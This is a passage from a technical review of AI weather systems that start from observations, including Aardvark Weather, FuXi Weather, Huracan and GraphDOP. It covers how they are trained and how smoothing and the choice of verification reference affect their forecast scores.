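Microwave soundings are sparse before 2000, so real observations can't supply many more years of training data, but simulated observations could. Xu and colleagues used ERA5 to calculate what three types of instrument would have measured in years for which they had no real data. Adding these values to the training data reduced analysis errors for almost all variables and levels. This result does not test the argument about sample size, because the simulated data added instruments but no extra days of weather. But ERA5 goes back to 1940, so the same method could in principle give HealDA decades of additional examples.

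Simulated readings also contain too little error. In FuXiWeather2, the simulations left out much of the error in real measurements, and the trained network relied disproportionately on those three instruments. A version of HealDA trained mostly on simulated data could likewise give real satellite readings too much weight.

### Limiting memorization at large scales

*Regularization* techniques discourage a network from memorizing its training data. HealDA overfitted even though its training included several of them, such as randomly switching off 5% of the values inside the network. Gupta and colleagues suggest regularizing the large scales more strongly than the small ones, but they did not test this on HealDA.

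*Climate in a Bottle* offers a precedent for treating scales separately. Its generator produces a weather state by removing noise from a random field in steps. The network overfitted only at the steps with strong noise, where only the largest patterns are visible. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore used a version from early in training, after about 500,000 examples, for the noisiest steps, and a version trained on 9.9 million examples for the cleanest. HealDA produces all scales in a single pass, so it would need another way to treat them separately.

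Reducing overfitting does not always improve results. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), masking some variables during training narrowed the gap between training and validation errors on both a 1-degree and a 4-degree grid. However, it reduced the final error of five-year simulations only on the 1-degree grid.

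## Aardvark Weather, FuXi Weather and XiChen: earlier AI systems that start from observations

Aardvark Weather, FuXi Weather and XiChen all produced global forecasts from observations before HealDA did. Unlike HealDA, each has its own forecast model, and their developers judged them mainly by their forecasts. At long lead times, those forecasts match or beat ECMWF's HRES on some measures, although the analyses they start from are far less accurate than ECMWF's. Much of the argument about these systems is over how less accurate analyses can lead to such competitive forecasts.

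### Aardvark Weather

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, which has three modules. An encoder estimates the starting state from observations, and a processor advances that state one day at a time, up to ten days. A decoder then converts the global forecast into temperature and wind forecasts for individual weather stations.

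Like HealDA, the encoder works without a background, but it uses no observations made after the analysis time. Its observation windows go back 1 to 24 hours, depending on the instrument, because a polar-orbiting satellite needs about a day to cover the globe while weather stations all report at once. Allen and colleagues kept each window as short as global coverage allowed because they worried about overfitting. They estimate that Aardvark uses about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. Its input includes infrared soundings, which HealDA lacks, but in compressed form, with one instrument's 8,461 channels reduced to 15 numbers.

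Satellite readings go onto a regular grid, which keeps only the latest reading in each cell. Stations, ships and balloons are too scattered for this, so a layer called SetConv spreads each of their readings to nearby grid points, over a distance it learns in training. It also records how much data lies near each point. A vision transformer then produces 24 fields on a grid with 1.5-degree spacing, about 170 km at the equator. The fields are temperature, humidity, geopotential and two wind components at four pressure levels, plus four surface quantities.

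The order of training gets around a shortage of data. The observations that Aardvark uses start in 2007, but ERA5 goes back much further. Allen and colleagues therefore trained the modules separately at first:

1. The encoder learned to reproduce ERA5 states from observations.
2. The processor learned to predict each ERA5 state from the one a day earlier, using data from 1979 onwards.
3. The processor then practised on the encoder's less accurate states. It has a separate transformer for each forecast day, and each one learned to continue from the output of the one before.
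4. The decoders, one for each lead time, learned to predict station measurements from the processor's forecasts.
5. Finally, all three modules trained together to improve one-day forecasts of a single quantity, with a version chosen for each region.

The whole process took about 100 GPU-hours.

In tests against ERA5 for 2018, Aardvark matched or beat the American GFS at most lead times for seven of eight headline variables, the exception being Z500. Aardvark approached the accuracy of HRES for most variables, but did worst high in the atmosphere and in the first few days. In a July 2024 preprint of the same work, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version overtook HRES on day 5 for humidity at 700 hPa, day 7 for west–east wind at that level and day 8 for temperature at 850 hPa. Its Z500 errors were larger than those of both physics-based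 systems out to eight days. The final version may overtake HRES on different days. For that version, the team also changed how they averaged the physics-based forecasts onto Aardvark's coarse grid, to avoid giving Aardvark an unfair advantage.

Allen and colleagues also removed groups of observations and retrained the encoder each time. This is a fairer test than Nvidia's single-date example, which withheld data that HealDA had been trained to use. Sounders on polar-orbiting satellites were the most important satellite instruments here too. Stations, ships and balloons mattered most for surface variables, but had a surprisingly large effect on geopotential, especially at low levels. This is probably because geopotential depends on surface pressure, which sounders do not measure directly.

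The main baseline for station forecasts was HRES with a simple statistical correction for each station. Aardvark's temperature forecasts were about as good over Europe and the United States, and better at all lead times over West Africa and the Pacific. Its wind forecasts had larger errors than corrected HRES over the United States and generally smaller ones over West Africa. Training all three modules together cut the error of one-day temperature forecasts by a further 6% globally and 3% over the United States. For comparison, Allen and colleagues note that the latest IFS upgrade improved surface scores by 2–6% and took a large team more than a year. All the station results are for 2018, at stations whose earlier measurements were in Aardvark's training data.

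### FuXi Weather and its six-hour cycle

*FuXi Weather* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the background and corrects it in a cycle that repeats every six hours. For an analysis at 06 UTC, the background is the six-hour forecast the system made from its own 00 UTC analysis. A network called FuXi-DA corrects this background with observations from three hours before the analysis time to four hours after it. The forecast model, FuXi, then starts from the corrected state, and its six-hour forecast becomes the background for 12 UTC. For the test, Sun and colleagues began with a background of zeros and let the cycle build up a realistic state from the observations.

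FuXi Weather uses a quarter-degree grid but few observations. They come from five microwave instruments on three satellites and from radio occultation, with none from stations, ships or balloons. Sun and colleagues trained FuXi-DA, the assimilation model, on about one year of data, compared with 37 years of ERA5 for the forecast model. They retrained it every month on the previous year's data to account for changes in the satellites. The backgrounds, or first guesses, used in training were forecasts started from ERA5 between six hours and five days earlier, so the network trained on both good and bad ones.

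Sun and colleagues tested how FuXi-DA spreads information from a single satellite observation. They took one made near Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, an hour before the analysis time, and raised its humidity-channel readings by 5°C. The network made the air in its analysis drier, which is physically correct because drier air absorbs less of the radiation from the warmer layers below. Channels that respond to higher layers produced corrections higher up, and the corrections were larger downwind of the observation. FuXi-DA learned these effects from examples, whereas in 4D-Var they come from the observation operator, the covariance matrix and the forecast model.

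Sun and colleagues also trained a version without the background. Its analyses had larger errors, with sharper peaks when satellite data were missing, and its forecasts were worse. Sun and colleagues count a forecast as skilful while its correlation score, also used in HealDA's tests, stays at 0.6 or above. Z500 forecasts stayed skilful for 9.5 days with the background and 8.25 days without it.

This loss of 1.25 days is much larger than Gupta and colleagues' experiments would suggest, since a background improved HealDA's analyses by only about 10%. The two systems' other inputs probably explain much of the difference. HealDA uses 24 hours of observations from many kinds of instrument, so a background adds less new information. Without a background, FuXi-DA has eight hours of data from a few satellites, and it had only a year of examples from which to learn the whole state of the atmosphere.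 The background also gives FuXi-DA access to what the forecast model learned from 37 years of ERA5.

Even with the background and fresh observations, FuXi Weather's analyses were poor. Sun and colleagues compared them with 42-hour forecasts that FuXi had made from ERA5. The analyses had similar errors for temperature, wind and geopotential at 300 and 500 hPa, and larger errors at 850 hPa. If errors then grow at the usual rate, FuXi Weather's forecasts should trail those from ERA5 by roughly two days, compared with half a day to a day for HealDA.

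FuXi Weather's ten-day forecasts nevertheless compare well with those of HRES. They were less accurate at first but became more accurate after 2 to 3.25 days for relative humidity and after 7.5 to 8 days for geopotential. They stayed skilful for longer than HRES forecasts for 7 of 15 variables and equally long for another 6. For Z500, they stayed skilful for 9.5 days, compared with 9.25 for HRES.

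Sun and colleagues also report that in central Africa, FuXi Weather's forecasts of surface pressure, temperature and low-level wind stayed skilful for all ten days, while those of HRES stayed skilful for only about two. But they scored FuXi Weather against ERA5, which it was trained to reproduce, and HRES against its own analyses. Where observations are sparse, an analysis depends heavily on the model used to produce it, so part of the gap may come from the different references rather than from better forecasts.

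### XiChen and neural versions of 4D-Var

Wang, Ni and colleagues introduced XiChen in 2025 as a system with "4D variational knowledge", and Gupta and colleagues describe its method as similar to 4D-Var. 4D-Var is easier to imitate with neural networks because, as Beucler and colleagues point out, they don't need separately written adjoint code. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train a network, can also calculate how a change in the starting state would affect the forecast.

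An AI system can therefore keep the cost function of 4D-Var but use a neural network as the forecast model and backpropagation instead of the adjoint. An earlier system, FengWu-4DVar, combined 4D-Var with a simplified version of the FengWu forecast model. According to Sun and colleagues, it assimilated only simulated observations taken from ERA5, so it did not have to handle real satellite data.

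This approach has the advantage over a direct mapping like Aardvark's that developers can adjust the weight of each observation without retraining the whole system, because the cost function sets those weights explicitly. However, XiChen's resemblance to 4D-Var did not lead to better analyses than those of the other two systems.

### Comparing the scores

Gupta and colleagues collected Z500 errors for all three systems, in m²/s² against ERA5:

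| | Grid spacing | Test period | Analysis | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark Weather | 1.5° | 2018 | 62 | 93 | 450 |
| FuXi Weather | 0.25° | 2023–2024 | 80 | 100 | 390 |
| XiChen | 1.41° | 2023 | 100 | 150 | 490 |

They read these numbers off published graphs, so small differences mean little. The grids and test years also differ. A coarse grid averages out fine detail, which lowers the error, although Z500 has little fine detail to lose. FuXi Weather also benefits from four hours of later observations that Aardvark doesn't use. These differences are probably too small to explain why all three analyses are at least twice as far from ERA5 as ECMWF's, which has an error of 26. HealDA later reached 46.6.

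The ranking changes between the analysis and day 5. FuXi Weather's analysis error is 29% larger than Aardvark's, but its five-day error is 390, the lowest of the three systems. It would be about 580 if errors grew equally fast in both systems. Over the five days, Aardvark's error grows about sevenfold and FuXi Weather's about fivefold. Some of this difference is natural, because large errors have less room to grow. FuXi Weather's forecast model may also be better. However, a system can get a low five-day error without either a good analysis or a more realistic forecast.

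### How smoothing hides analysis error

All three systems use forecast models trained over many steps, meaning that each model runs forward for several days during training and is penalized for its errors along the way. After five days, the exact position of a small low is often unpredictable. As Beucler and colleagues explain, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error is then the average of all the plausible outcomes, which is smoother than any one of them. The network therefore learns to weaken features it cannot place reliably.

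A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a forecast's highs and lows are as strong as the real ones, and their correlation with the real ones is r. If the model multiplies all its departures from normal by a factor a, the mean squared error, relative to the real variance, is

1 + a² − 2ar

The RMSE is lowest when a = r. Early in a forecast, when r = 0.9, weakening the highs and lows by 10% reduces the RMSE by only 2.5%. When r has fallen to 0.6, weakening them by 40% is best and reduces the RMSE by 11%. At r = 0.3, the reduction is 19%. Because the benefit grows with lead time, a smoothed forecast can have a much higher RMSE than a sharp one at first but a lower RMSE after a week. Aardvark and FuXi Weather both show this pattern against HRES.

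Smoothing can also raise correlation scores. Weakening all features equally leaves the correlation unchanged, but smoothing mostly removes small features, which are the hardest to predict. Suppose large patterns make up 80% of the variance and have a correlation of 0.7 with reality, while small ones make up 20% and have a correlation of 0.1. The full forecast has a correlation of 0.58, just below the threshold for skill. If the model leaves out the small patterns, the correlation rises to 0.63, and the forecast counts as skilful although it contains less information. An effect of this size could account for FuXi Weather's quarter-day lead over HRES.

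Gupta and colleagues' central criticism of earlier work is that a good forecast at day 7 or 10 need not mean a good analysis. They say the gains of both Aardvark and FuXi Weather at long lead times come with visibly smoothed fields. They also expect that such forecast models would do even better if they started from ERA5, which would leave the problem of data assimilation unsolved.

Allen and colleagues partly agree. They describe blurring as a by-product of training for long lead times, but report that Aardvark's forecasts still contain meaningful signals at those lead times, based on how strongly the fields vary at each scale and from day to day. The calculation above is consistent with both views, because smoothing lowers the error of a forecast that has some skill but can't create skill where r is zero. Smoothing also makes the scores at long lead times nearly useless for judging the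 analysis. The scores at the start and after one day are better evidence, and on those all three systems are far behind ECMWF.

### Judging the whole chain

Sun and colleagues hold that the main test of such a system is whether it produces reliable and accurate forecasts when it runs in its own cycle. Users see the forecast, not the analysis, so a farmer in West Africa who gets a better temperature forecast has no reason to object if the forecast model makes up for a weak analysis. The case for Aardvark's joint training depends on this argument, because the training adjusts the encoder to improve station forecasts even if the analysis moves further from ERA5.

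The argument holds better for some users than for others. Suppose a wind farm has to shut down its turbines at 25 metres per second, and the wind in five days is equally likely to be 30 or 10 metres per second, depending on whether a storm hits. A forecast of 20 has an RMSE of 10, while a forecast that picks one of the two outcomes at random has an RMSE of 14. The smooth forecast scores better but never warns of a shutdown. An ensemble would show both possibilities, but all three systems produce single forecasts. The argument also fails for anyone who wants to use the analysis in another forecast model or to study the present weather.

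The two standards need not conflict, as FuXiWeather2, the successor to FuXi Weather, shows. Xu and colleagues reported forecast scores for the whole chain, including a skilful lead time for Z500 of 9.75 days, against 9.25 for HRES. They scored each system against its own analyses and had trained the forecast model over as many as 20 steps, or five days, so these scores are open to the same criticism. But they also tested the analyses separately, by running the same forecast model from ERA5 and from FuXiWeather2's analyses. They then compared the 12-hour forecasts with measurements from stations, ships and balloons. With both of the forecast models they tried, FuXiWeather2's analyses gave lower errors than ERA5 at the surface and below the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up.

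Another test used radio occultation data from a commercial provider, which none of the systems had assimilated. Below about 9 km, FuXiWeather2's analyses agreed with these data better than ERA5 or the analyses behind HRES and GFS did. Smoothing can also lower errors against measurements, so the margin may be partly artificial, but smoothing late in the forecast cannot explain it because the test compared analyses.

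The gains near the ground are also consistent with how FuXiWeather2 was trained. Xu and colleagues gave direct measurements a weight of 0.2 for surface quantities, falling to 0.02 above the 500 hPa level. The model could therefore learn to correct some of ERA5's errors near the surface, but higher up it learned almost entirely from ERA5.

All these results come from past observations. A weather service would also have to deal with late data, new instruments and sensors that drift. Allen and colleagues suggest training on simulated data for instruments with no past record, and retraining regularly on the latest few months of data as sensors change. They also say Aardvark would need a finer grid and an ensemble before it could become a full operational system.

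## Huracan: an AI ensemble of starting states, and how scoring choices change the ranking

Huracan, which Ni and colleagues at Microsoft published in August 2025, produces 48 analyses per start time and starts a forecast from each. Aardvark Weather, FuXi Weather, XiChen and HealDA each produce one. Among AI systems that start from observations, Huracan was the first with reported scores close to those of ENS, ECMWF's ensemble. Gupta and colleagues dispute those scores because Ni and colleagues scored each system against its own analyses.

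### Why an ensemble needs more than one starting state

Suppose HealDA places a low 100 km too far south. Every forecast that starts from this analysis inherits the error. A forecast model with some randomness, such as FourCastNet3, makes the ensemble members diverge over the following days, but at first they all have the low in nearly the same wrong position. The ensemble might give a town to the north a 5% chance of a gale when the real chance is 30%.

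This overconfidence raises the CRPS. If the errors of an analysis follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average CRPS is about 0.80σ, the same as its average absolute error. A large ensemble centred on the same analysis, with a spread that matches the error, has an average CRPS of about 0.56σ, which is 29% lower even though its central estimate is no more accurate.

Forecasters check for overconfidence with the *spread–skill ratio*, which divides the ensemble's spread by the RMSE of its average and should be close to 1. Gupta and colleagues found that forecasts started from HealDA had a much lower ratio than ENS for much of the forecast. FourCastNet3's spread was the same whether it started from HealDA or ERA5, even though its errors were larger with HealDA.

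A single starting state also limits the benefit of averaging. According to ECMWF, its ensemble average is as accurate on day 9 as an individual member is on day 7. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, but not errors they share, including those from a common starting state. This probably explains why individual HealDA forecasts were about as accurate as individual ENS members, while the HealDA ensemble was up to a day behind the ENS ensemble.

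### How Huracan produces 48 analyses

ECMWF gets its varied starting states from many separate 4D-Var analyses, which use more than half of its data assimilation computing. Huracan needs only one step of a neural network for each analysis. Ni and colleagues describe this network as "a forecasting model with assimilation added on top".

The forecast model takes two states six hours apart and predicts the next two. The assimilation model has the same design, but for each time step it also receives 269 maps of observations from the preceding six hours. It can therefore advance the background and correct it in a single pass. Because of random numbers inside the network, the same background and observations can produce different analyses.

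Training determines how much the outputs vary. For each example, the network produced two outputs from different random numbers, and the training algorithm used the CRPS to score them as a pair. The score rewards spread between the outputs but penalizes their distance from the truth, and two outputs that differ too much are both likely to be far from it. The network therefore learns to vary its output most where the observations leave the most uncertainty.

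For the test on 2024, Ni and colleagues started all 48 members from the same ERA5 state on 1 October 2023. Each member then ran its own cycle, using its previous analyses as the background. After three months, the ERA5 state should have had a negligible effect, and the differences between members came from the random numbers.

Huracan works on a one-degree grid and estimates 72 quantities, including temperature, humidity, wind and geopotential at 13 levels. Like HealDA, it uses microwave sounders, radio occultation, weather stations and balloons. Unlike HealDA, it also uses infrared sounders and images from geostationary satellites, but it does not use aircraft winds or winds that satellites infer from the roughness of the sea. Small neural networks first compress the bulkiest data, reducing an infrared spectrum from 16,921 channels to 32 numbers. Huracan fills in a zero where a grid cell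 has no observation.

Ni and colleagues first trained the network as an ordinary forecast model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. They then added observations from 2010 to 2022 and trained it to reproduce ERA5 over eight consecutive assimilation steps, or four days. The first background in each sequence was ERA5. With only one step, the network could have done well by relying on this accurate background and making little use of the observations. Over four days the influence of the original background fades, so the network has to use the observations to stay close to ERA5. Finally, the team trained the assimilation and forecast models together.

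The finished system can run indefinitely without a physics-based model, but it has learned some of ERA5's errors. Ni and colleagues argue that the long training sequences reduce this problem by favouring analyses that lead to accurate forecasts several days later.

### Huracan against ECMWF's ensemble

Ni and colleagues compared ten-day forecasts from 100 start times in 2024. By CRPS, Huracan was better than ENS, or at most 2% worse, in 559 of 697 combinations of variable and lead time (80.2%).

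The 697 combinations cover 17 variables at 41 lead times, six hours apart. Ten of the variables are temperature or humidity, where Huracan is strongest. Five are geopotential or sea-level pressure, where it is weakest, and the other two are winds at 10 metres. A different set of variables would have given a different percentage. Still, even if Huracan matched or beat ENS in all 492 combinations for the other 12 variables, it must also have done so in at least 67 of the 205 for geopotential and pressure.

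A second comparison is a better test of the analyses. Ni and colleagues built a system called Huracan-Hybrid by fine-tuning their forecast model on ECMWF's analyses and starting it from the ENS starting states. Huracan matched or beat Huracan-Hybrid in 65.1% of the combinations. It was generally competitive in temperature, humidity and near-surface wind, but fell further behind in geopotential and pressure. Because the two systems use similar forecast models, this gap suggests a weakness in Huracan's analyses of geopotential and pressure, where HealDA is also weakest.

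Huracan's ensemble has more spread than ENS at the start but too little around days 3 to 5. Ni and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause of the shortage, because in a training year the spread–skill ratio stayed above 1 for all ten days. A network that has partly memorized its training data makes smaller errors in those years, so it learns a spread too small for new weather.

### How a smoother reference lowers the error

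A score like the CRPS rewards honest forecasts only if every system is scored against the same reference. Gupta and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that always uses the long-term average for the place and date as both its forecast and its analysis. Scored against its own analysis, the forecast gets a perfect CRPS of zero, but it contains no information about the coming weather.

Real analyses are far less smooth than that, but a milder version of the problem affects them. Suppose the large-scale part of a humidity forecast has a mean squared error of 0.5, and the forecast and the reference each contain small-scale detail with a variance of 0.2. After a few days, the small-scale detail in the forecast is unrelated to that in the reference, so the total mean squared error is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. If the reference loses its detail, the total falls to 0.7 and the RMSE falls by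 12%, although the forecast has not changed.

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect by scoring three sets of forecasts against both ERA5 and HealDA's analyses. The forecasts came from ENS, FourCastNet3 started from ERA5, and FourCastNet3 started from HealDA. For humidity at 700 hPa, switching the reference from ERA5 to HealDA's smoother analyses improved all three scores by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. This improvement is as large as the difference between the systems, since the forecasts started from HealDA trailed the other two by about 18 hours when scored against ERA5. For Z500, the switch made almost no difference or made the scores slightly worse, because HealDA's geopotential is slightly noisy rather than smooth.

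They also showed that the choice of reference can reverse a ranking. Scored against ERA5, FourCastNet3's forecasts started from HealDA were worse than those started from ERA5 for most variables and levels. When each set was scored against its own analyses, the forecasts from HealDA appeared up to about 20% better for some temperatures and humidities high in the atmosphere.

Gupta and colleagues did not rescore Huracan's forecasts, so their experiments show that its scores could be too good but do not establish by how much. Some effect is to be expected, because Huracan's reference is the average of 48 analyses from independent cycles, and averaging removes the details on which they disagree. ECMWF creates its starting states by adding perturbations to one central analysis. The perturbations largely cancel in the average, leaving the central analysis's detail. Ni and colleagues themselves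 report that Huracan's average is slightly smoother than ECMWF's.

However, this scoring method puts Huracan at a disadvantage at the start of a forecast. The ensemble average is also the reference at that point, so the CRPS depends only on the spread, and a wider ensemble scores worse even if its spread is realistic. Ni and colleagues therefore set aside the first two time steps when they discuss the results by variable.

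### The case for scoring against one's own analysis

Ni and colleagues followed established practice in scoring forecasts against their own analyses. A World Meteorological Organization manual (WMO, 2023) requires weather centres to do this, including when they calculate the CRPS of their ensembles. ECMWF coordinates the exchange of scores for single forecasts so that centres can compare and improve their systems.

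This method is convenient because an analysis covers the whole globe, while direct measurements are sparse. Its well-known weakness is that a forecast and the analysis from the same system can share errors, which makes the scores too optimistic (Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues, 2020, *"Twin-analysis" verification*).

In the single-temperature example used earlier to explain 4D-Var, the background forecast had an error variance of 4 and the analysis had one of 0.8. Because the analysis keeps part of the background's error, the average squared difference between them is only 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. The background therefore appears to have a typical error of 1.8°C when its true error is 2°C. If it were compared with another system's analysis that had the same error variance but independent errors, the average squared difference would be 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, and its typical error would appear to be 2.2°C.

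Using ERA5 as the common reference has a drawback too, because it favours HealDA, which learned to imitate ERA5. Gupta and colleagues list CRPS values against both kinds of reference. They read the Huracan values off published graphs. Those values are for 2024, while the others are for 2022.

| System | Reference | Z500, day 5 (m²/s²) | 850 hPa temperature, day 1 (°C) | 850 hPa temperature, day 5 (°C) | 2-metre temperature, day 1 (°C) | 2-metre temperature, day 5 (°C) |
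|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | ERA5 | 115 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet3 | ERA5 | 138 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| ENS | Own analysis | 114 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet3 | Own analysis | 138 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Huracan | Own analysis | 130 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Scoring each system against its own analysis instead of ERA5 does not always favour AI. On day 1, the change lowers the error for temperature at 850 hPa by 18% for ENS but only 13% for HealDA, and HealDA loses its narrow lead for 2-metre temperature. By day 5, the reduction at 850 hPa is 3% for ENS and 6% for HealDA. This is consistent with the two effects described above, because shared errors matter less as a forecast drifts from its starting state, while a smooth reference lowers the error at every lead time.

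The table also gives a rough idea of which of Huracan's leads are secure. Its five-day lead over ENS for temperature at 850 hPa is about 3%. That could easily be an artefact, because HealDA gained at least that much more than ENS when the scoring switched to HealDA's own smoother reference. Huracan's 7% lead for 2-metre temperature is harder to dismiss, since HealDA gained no more than ENS from the switch for that variable. Huracan's Z500 error is 14% larger than ENS's, and smoothing cannot explain much of that gap. All three comparisons are approximate because the test years differ.

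The WMO's rules also include a safeguard that Huracan's evaluation lacks. Centres must score single forecasts of upper-air temperature, wind and geopotential a second time, against a common set of weather balloons, and score surface forecasts against stations. The rules also forbid extra smoothing when centres transfer forecasts and analyses to the 1.5-degree scoring grid. They do not address analyses that were already too smooth, but such analyses are less of a problem with physics-based models because these models generate their own fine detail.

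In *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015) replace the usual analysis with a perturbed one from an ensemble, a remedy that would suit Huracan. In the temperature example, a perturbation with a variance of 0.8 raises the average squared difference from 3.2 to 4, the background's true error variance. The match is exact only under strict conditions, including an optimal analysis, a large ensemble and a spread equal to the error of the average. But Bowler and colleagues conclude that a perturbed analysis is better than an unperturbed one in most cases. Ni and colleagues could use one of their 48 analyses as the reference instead of the average, which would also restore much of the missing detail. Each score would be more accurate, but the ranking would still not be fully reliable because the systems would have different references.

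### How later observations help a forecast

The comparison also depends on *look-ahead*, which is how many hours past the analysis time a system may use observations from. ERA5 has nine hours of look-ahead at 00 and 12 UTC but only three at 06 and 18 UTC.

Gupta and colleagues found that FourCastNet3's forecasts from ERA5 were better by 3 to 6 hours of lead time when they started at 00 or 12 UTC than at 06 or 18 UTC. Forecasts from HealDA, which has three hours of look-ahead at all four times, hardly changed with the start time. HealDA would therefore appear 3 to 6 hours further behind ERA5 in a comparison at 00 and 12 UTC than in one at 06 and 18 UTC. FourCastNet3 also seems to have learned this difference during training, since its ensemble had more spread when it started from the 06 and 18 UTC states, which draw on less information.

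Using observations from the three hours after the starting time improves HealDA's forecasts by about three hours of lead time, or 3% of CRPS. Huracan uses no such later observations, while Ni and colleagues note that ECMWF's starting states for 00 UTC use observations received until 03 UTC. If three more hours of observations helped Huracan as much as they help HealDA, its scores would improve by more than the 2% margin that Ni and colleagues count as a tie. The lack of later observations partly offsets any advantage Huracan gets from its smoother reference.

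Gupta and colleagues write in their introduction that differences in look-ahead can be worth 12 hours or more, but they found a much smaller effect in their own experiments. So for the systems they tested, the choice of reference matters more than look-ahead, at least for humidity.

### What a fair test would fix

A fair test would score every system against the same references. Gupta and colleagues recommend a reference that does not come from an AI system, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or direct observations. Each has biases, so a ranking is most convincing if it holds for several of them. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) also calls for tests against observations and for methods to account for smoothing.

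Some smoothing is in the forecasts themselves, so scoring them against a common reference does not remove its effect. Bonavita and Geer (2026) point out in *Separating the signal from the noise* that RMSE and CRPS measure total error but do not directly measure how much information a forecast contains. A test could therefore also report how strongly each forecast varies at each scale, as Gupta and colleagues do for FourCastNet3.

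All systems would also need the same start times, observation cut-off, test period and scoring grid. For real-time use, the cut-off should depend on when an observation reaches the weather centre, not when an instrument made it. Ensembles of different sizes need a corrected CRPS, because the ordinary formula penalizes small ones. Gupta and colleagues applied this correction when they compared a 16-member ensemble with the 50-member ENS. Comparing the analyses alone would require starting the same forecast model from each of them.

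The number of wins is a poor summary of such a test because Huracan's 559 wins are far from independent. If it beats ENS in 2-metre temperature at 96 hours, it will probably also do so at 102 hours. Bröcker and colleagues warn that one or a few years is a short test period for judging weather forecasts. The WMO suggests estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results in blocks of about three days, since forecasts from neighbouring days tend to succeed or fail together.

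Ni and colleagues could do much of this without new forecasts by rescoring their 2024 forecasts from Huracan, Huracan-Hybrid and ENS against ERA5, ECMWF's analyses and weather balloon measurements. If Huracan kept its lead in temperature and humidity against all three, its smooth reference could not explain that lead.

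## AI-DOP and WeatherNext 3: forecasting models that read observations directly

HealDA, Aardvark Weather, FuXi Weather and Huracan start from observations, but each learned from the ERA5 reanalysis what an atmospheric state should look like. ECMWF's direct observation prediction project, AI-DOP, uses no reanalysis. Its models learn to predict future observations from past ones, and since 2025 they have matched the IFS on some measures, mostly near the ground and in the tropics. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3, published in September 2026, takes in raw satellite images but still starts from an ECMWF analysis.

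### Predicting the next observations

For training, an AI-DOP model receives the observations from one stretch of time and has to predict those from the next. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models* (2026) writes the goal as a probability distribution:

p(yₖ₊₁ | yₖ₋ₘ, …, yₖ)

Here yₖ denotes all the observations in time window k, and m sets how far back the model's input observations go. The formula contains no atmospheric state, no forecast model and no observation operator.

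A single thermometer shows why this can work. Suppose the true temperature changes between readings by a random amount with a variance of 0.5, and the thermometer's errors have a variance of 1. Using both variances, data assimilation weights the readings as in the earlier 4D-Var example, with half the weight on the latest, a quarter on the one before, and so on. With a long enough record, a regression that predicts each reading from the earlier ones would find the same weights without being given either variance or any true temperatures. Random errors in its training targets average out, but systematic errors remain, so if the thermometer always reads a degree too warm, the regression's forecasts will be a degree too warm as well.

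Training on data from many kinds of instrument can also lead the network to infer quantities it isn't trained to predict. Lean, in *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, gives the example of sunlight glinting off the sea, which depends on how rough the water is, and so on the wind. A network that predicts the glint well must have some internal representation of the wind.

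The motivation for forecasting directly from observations is that AI models trained on a reanalysis inherit its limits. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. It also cites an estimate by George Craig that better forecast models could add one or two days of lead time, and better starting states four or five. The 5% figure probably overstates the missed opportunity, because neighbouring satellite readings largely repeat one another. But some valuable data, such as infrared readings affected by cloud, go unused because they are difficult to assimilate.

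### GraphDOP

*Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in July. *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) presented a full forecasting model that December. In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) call GraphDOP the first skilful global model for medium-range forecasts that learned only from observations.

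*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of GraphDOP, which takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts those of the next 12. An encoder links each observation to the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of about one degree, and produces 1,024 numbers for each grid point. These numbers form the *latent state*, which need not contain anything recognizable as temperature or wind. A transformer moves the latent state forward in four steps of three hours. After each step, a decoder predicts each observation from the latent state at the three grid points nearest to it. For longer forecasts, GraphDOP uses its predicted observations as the next input.

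The encoder acts as the data assimilation system, the transformer as the forecast model and the decoder as the observation operator, but the network learns all three together. This joint learning also lets it fill gaps in the observations. Aircraft often measure the wind at 200 hPa along busy flight routes but rarely over the Southern Ocean, while satellite sounders cover both. The network can learn how soundings relate to the wind along the flight routes, then apply that relationship over the Southern Ocean. GraphDOP produces complete global maps of the 200 hPa wind.

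Few direct measurements exist to check such maps where the gaps are, so ECMWF's researchers also test whether the predicted fields fit together physically. Away from the equator, the wind high above the ground blows nearly along lines of equal geopotential, and its strength depends on the Coriolis parameter f, which represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. Lean's slides derive f from the model's predictions:

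f = (v ∂Φ/∂x − u ∂Φ/∂y) / (u² + v²)

where u and v are the west–east and south–north winds, Φ is geopotential, and x and y are distances to the east and north. The true f depends only on latitude and is about 0.0001 per second at 45°N. A westerly wind of 20 metres per second there should therefore come with a drop in geopotential of about 200 m²/s² for every 100 km to the north. Nobody gave the network this rule, so if the derived f is close to the true one, the network must have learned the balance from observations.

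Lean reports signs of physical consistency. Ángel Rivera, a former meteorologist at the Spanish weather service, is more cautious. In *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* (2026), he points out that plausible structures don't prove that a model respects every balance or would respond correctly to any disturbance.

Backpropagation also gives GraphDOP an adjoint, which can show which observations influenced a forecast. Boucher and colleagues used it on a storm that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022 to find which readings from one channel of the ATMS sounder had mattered most 24, 48 and 72 hours before landfall.

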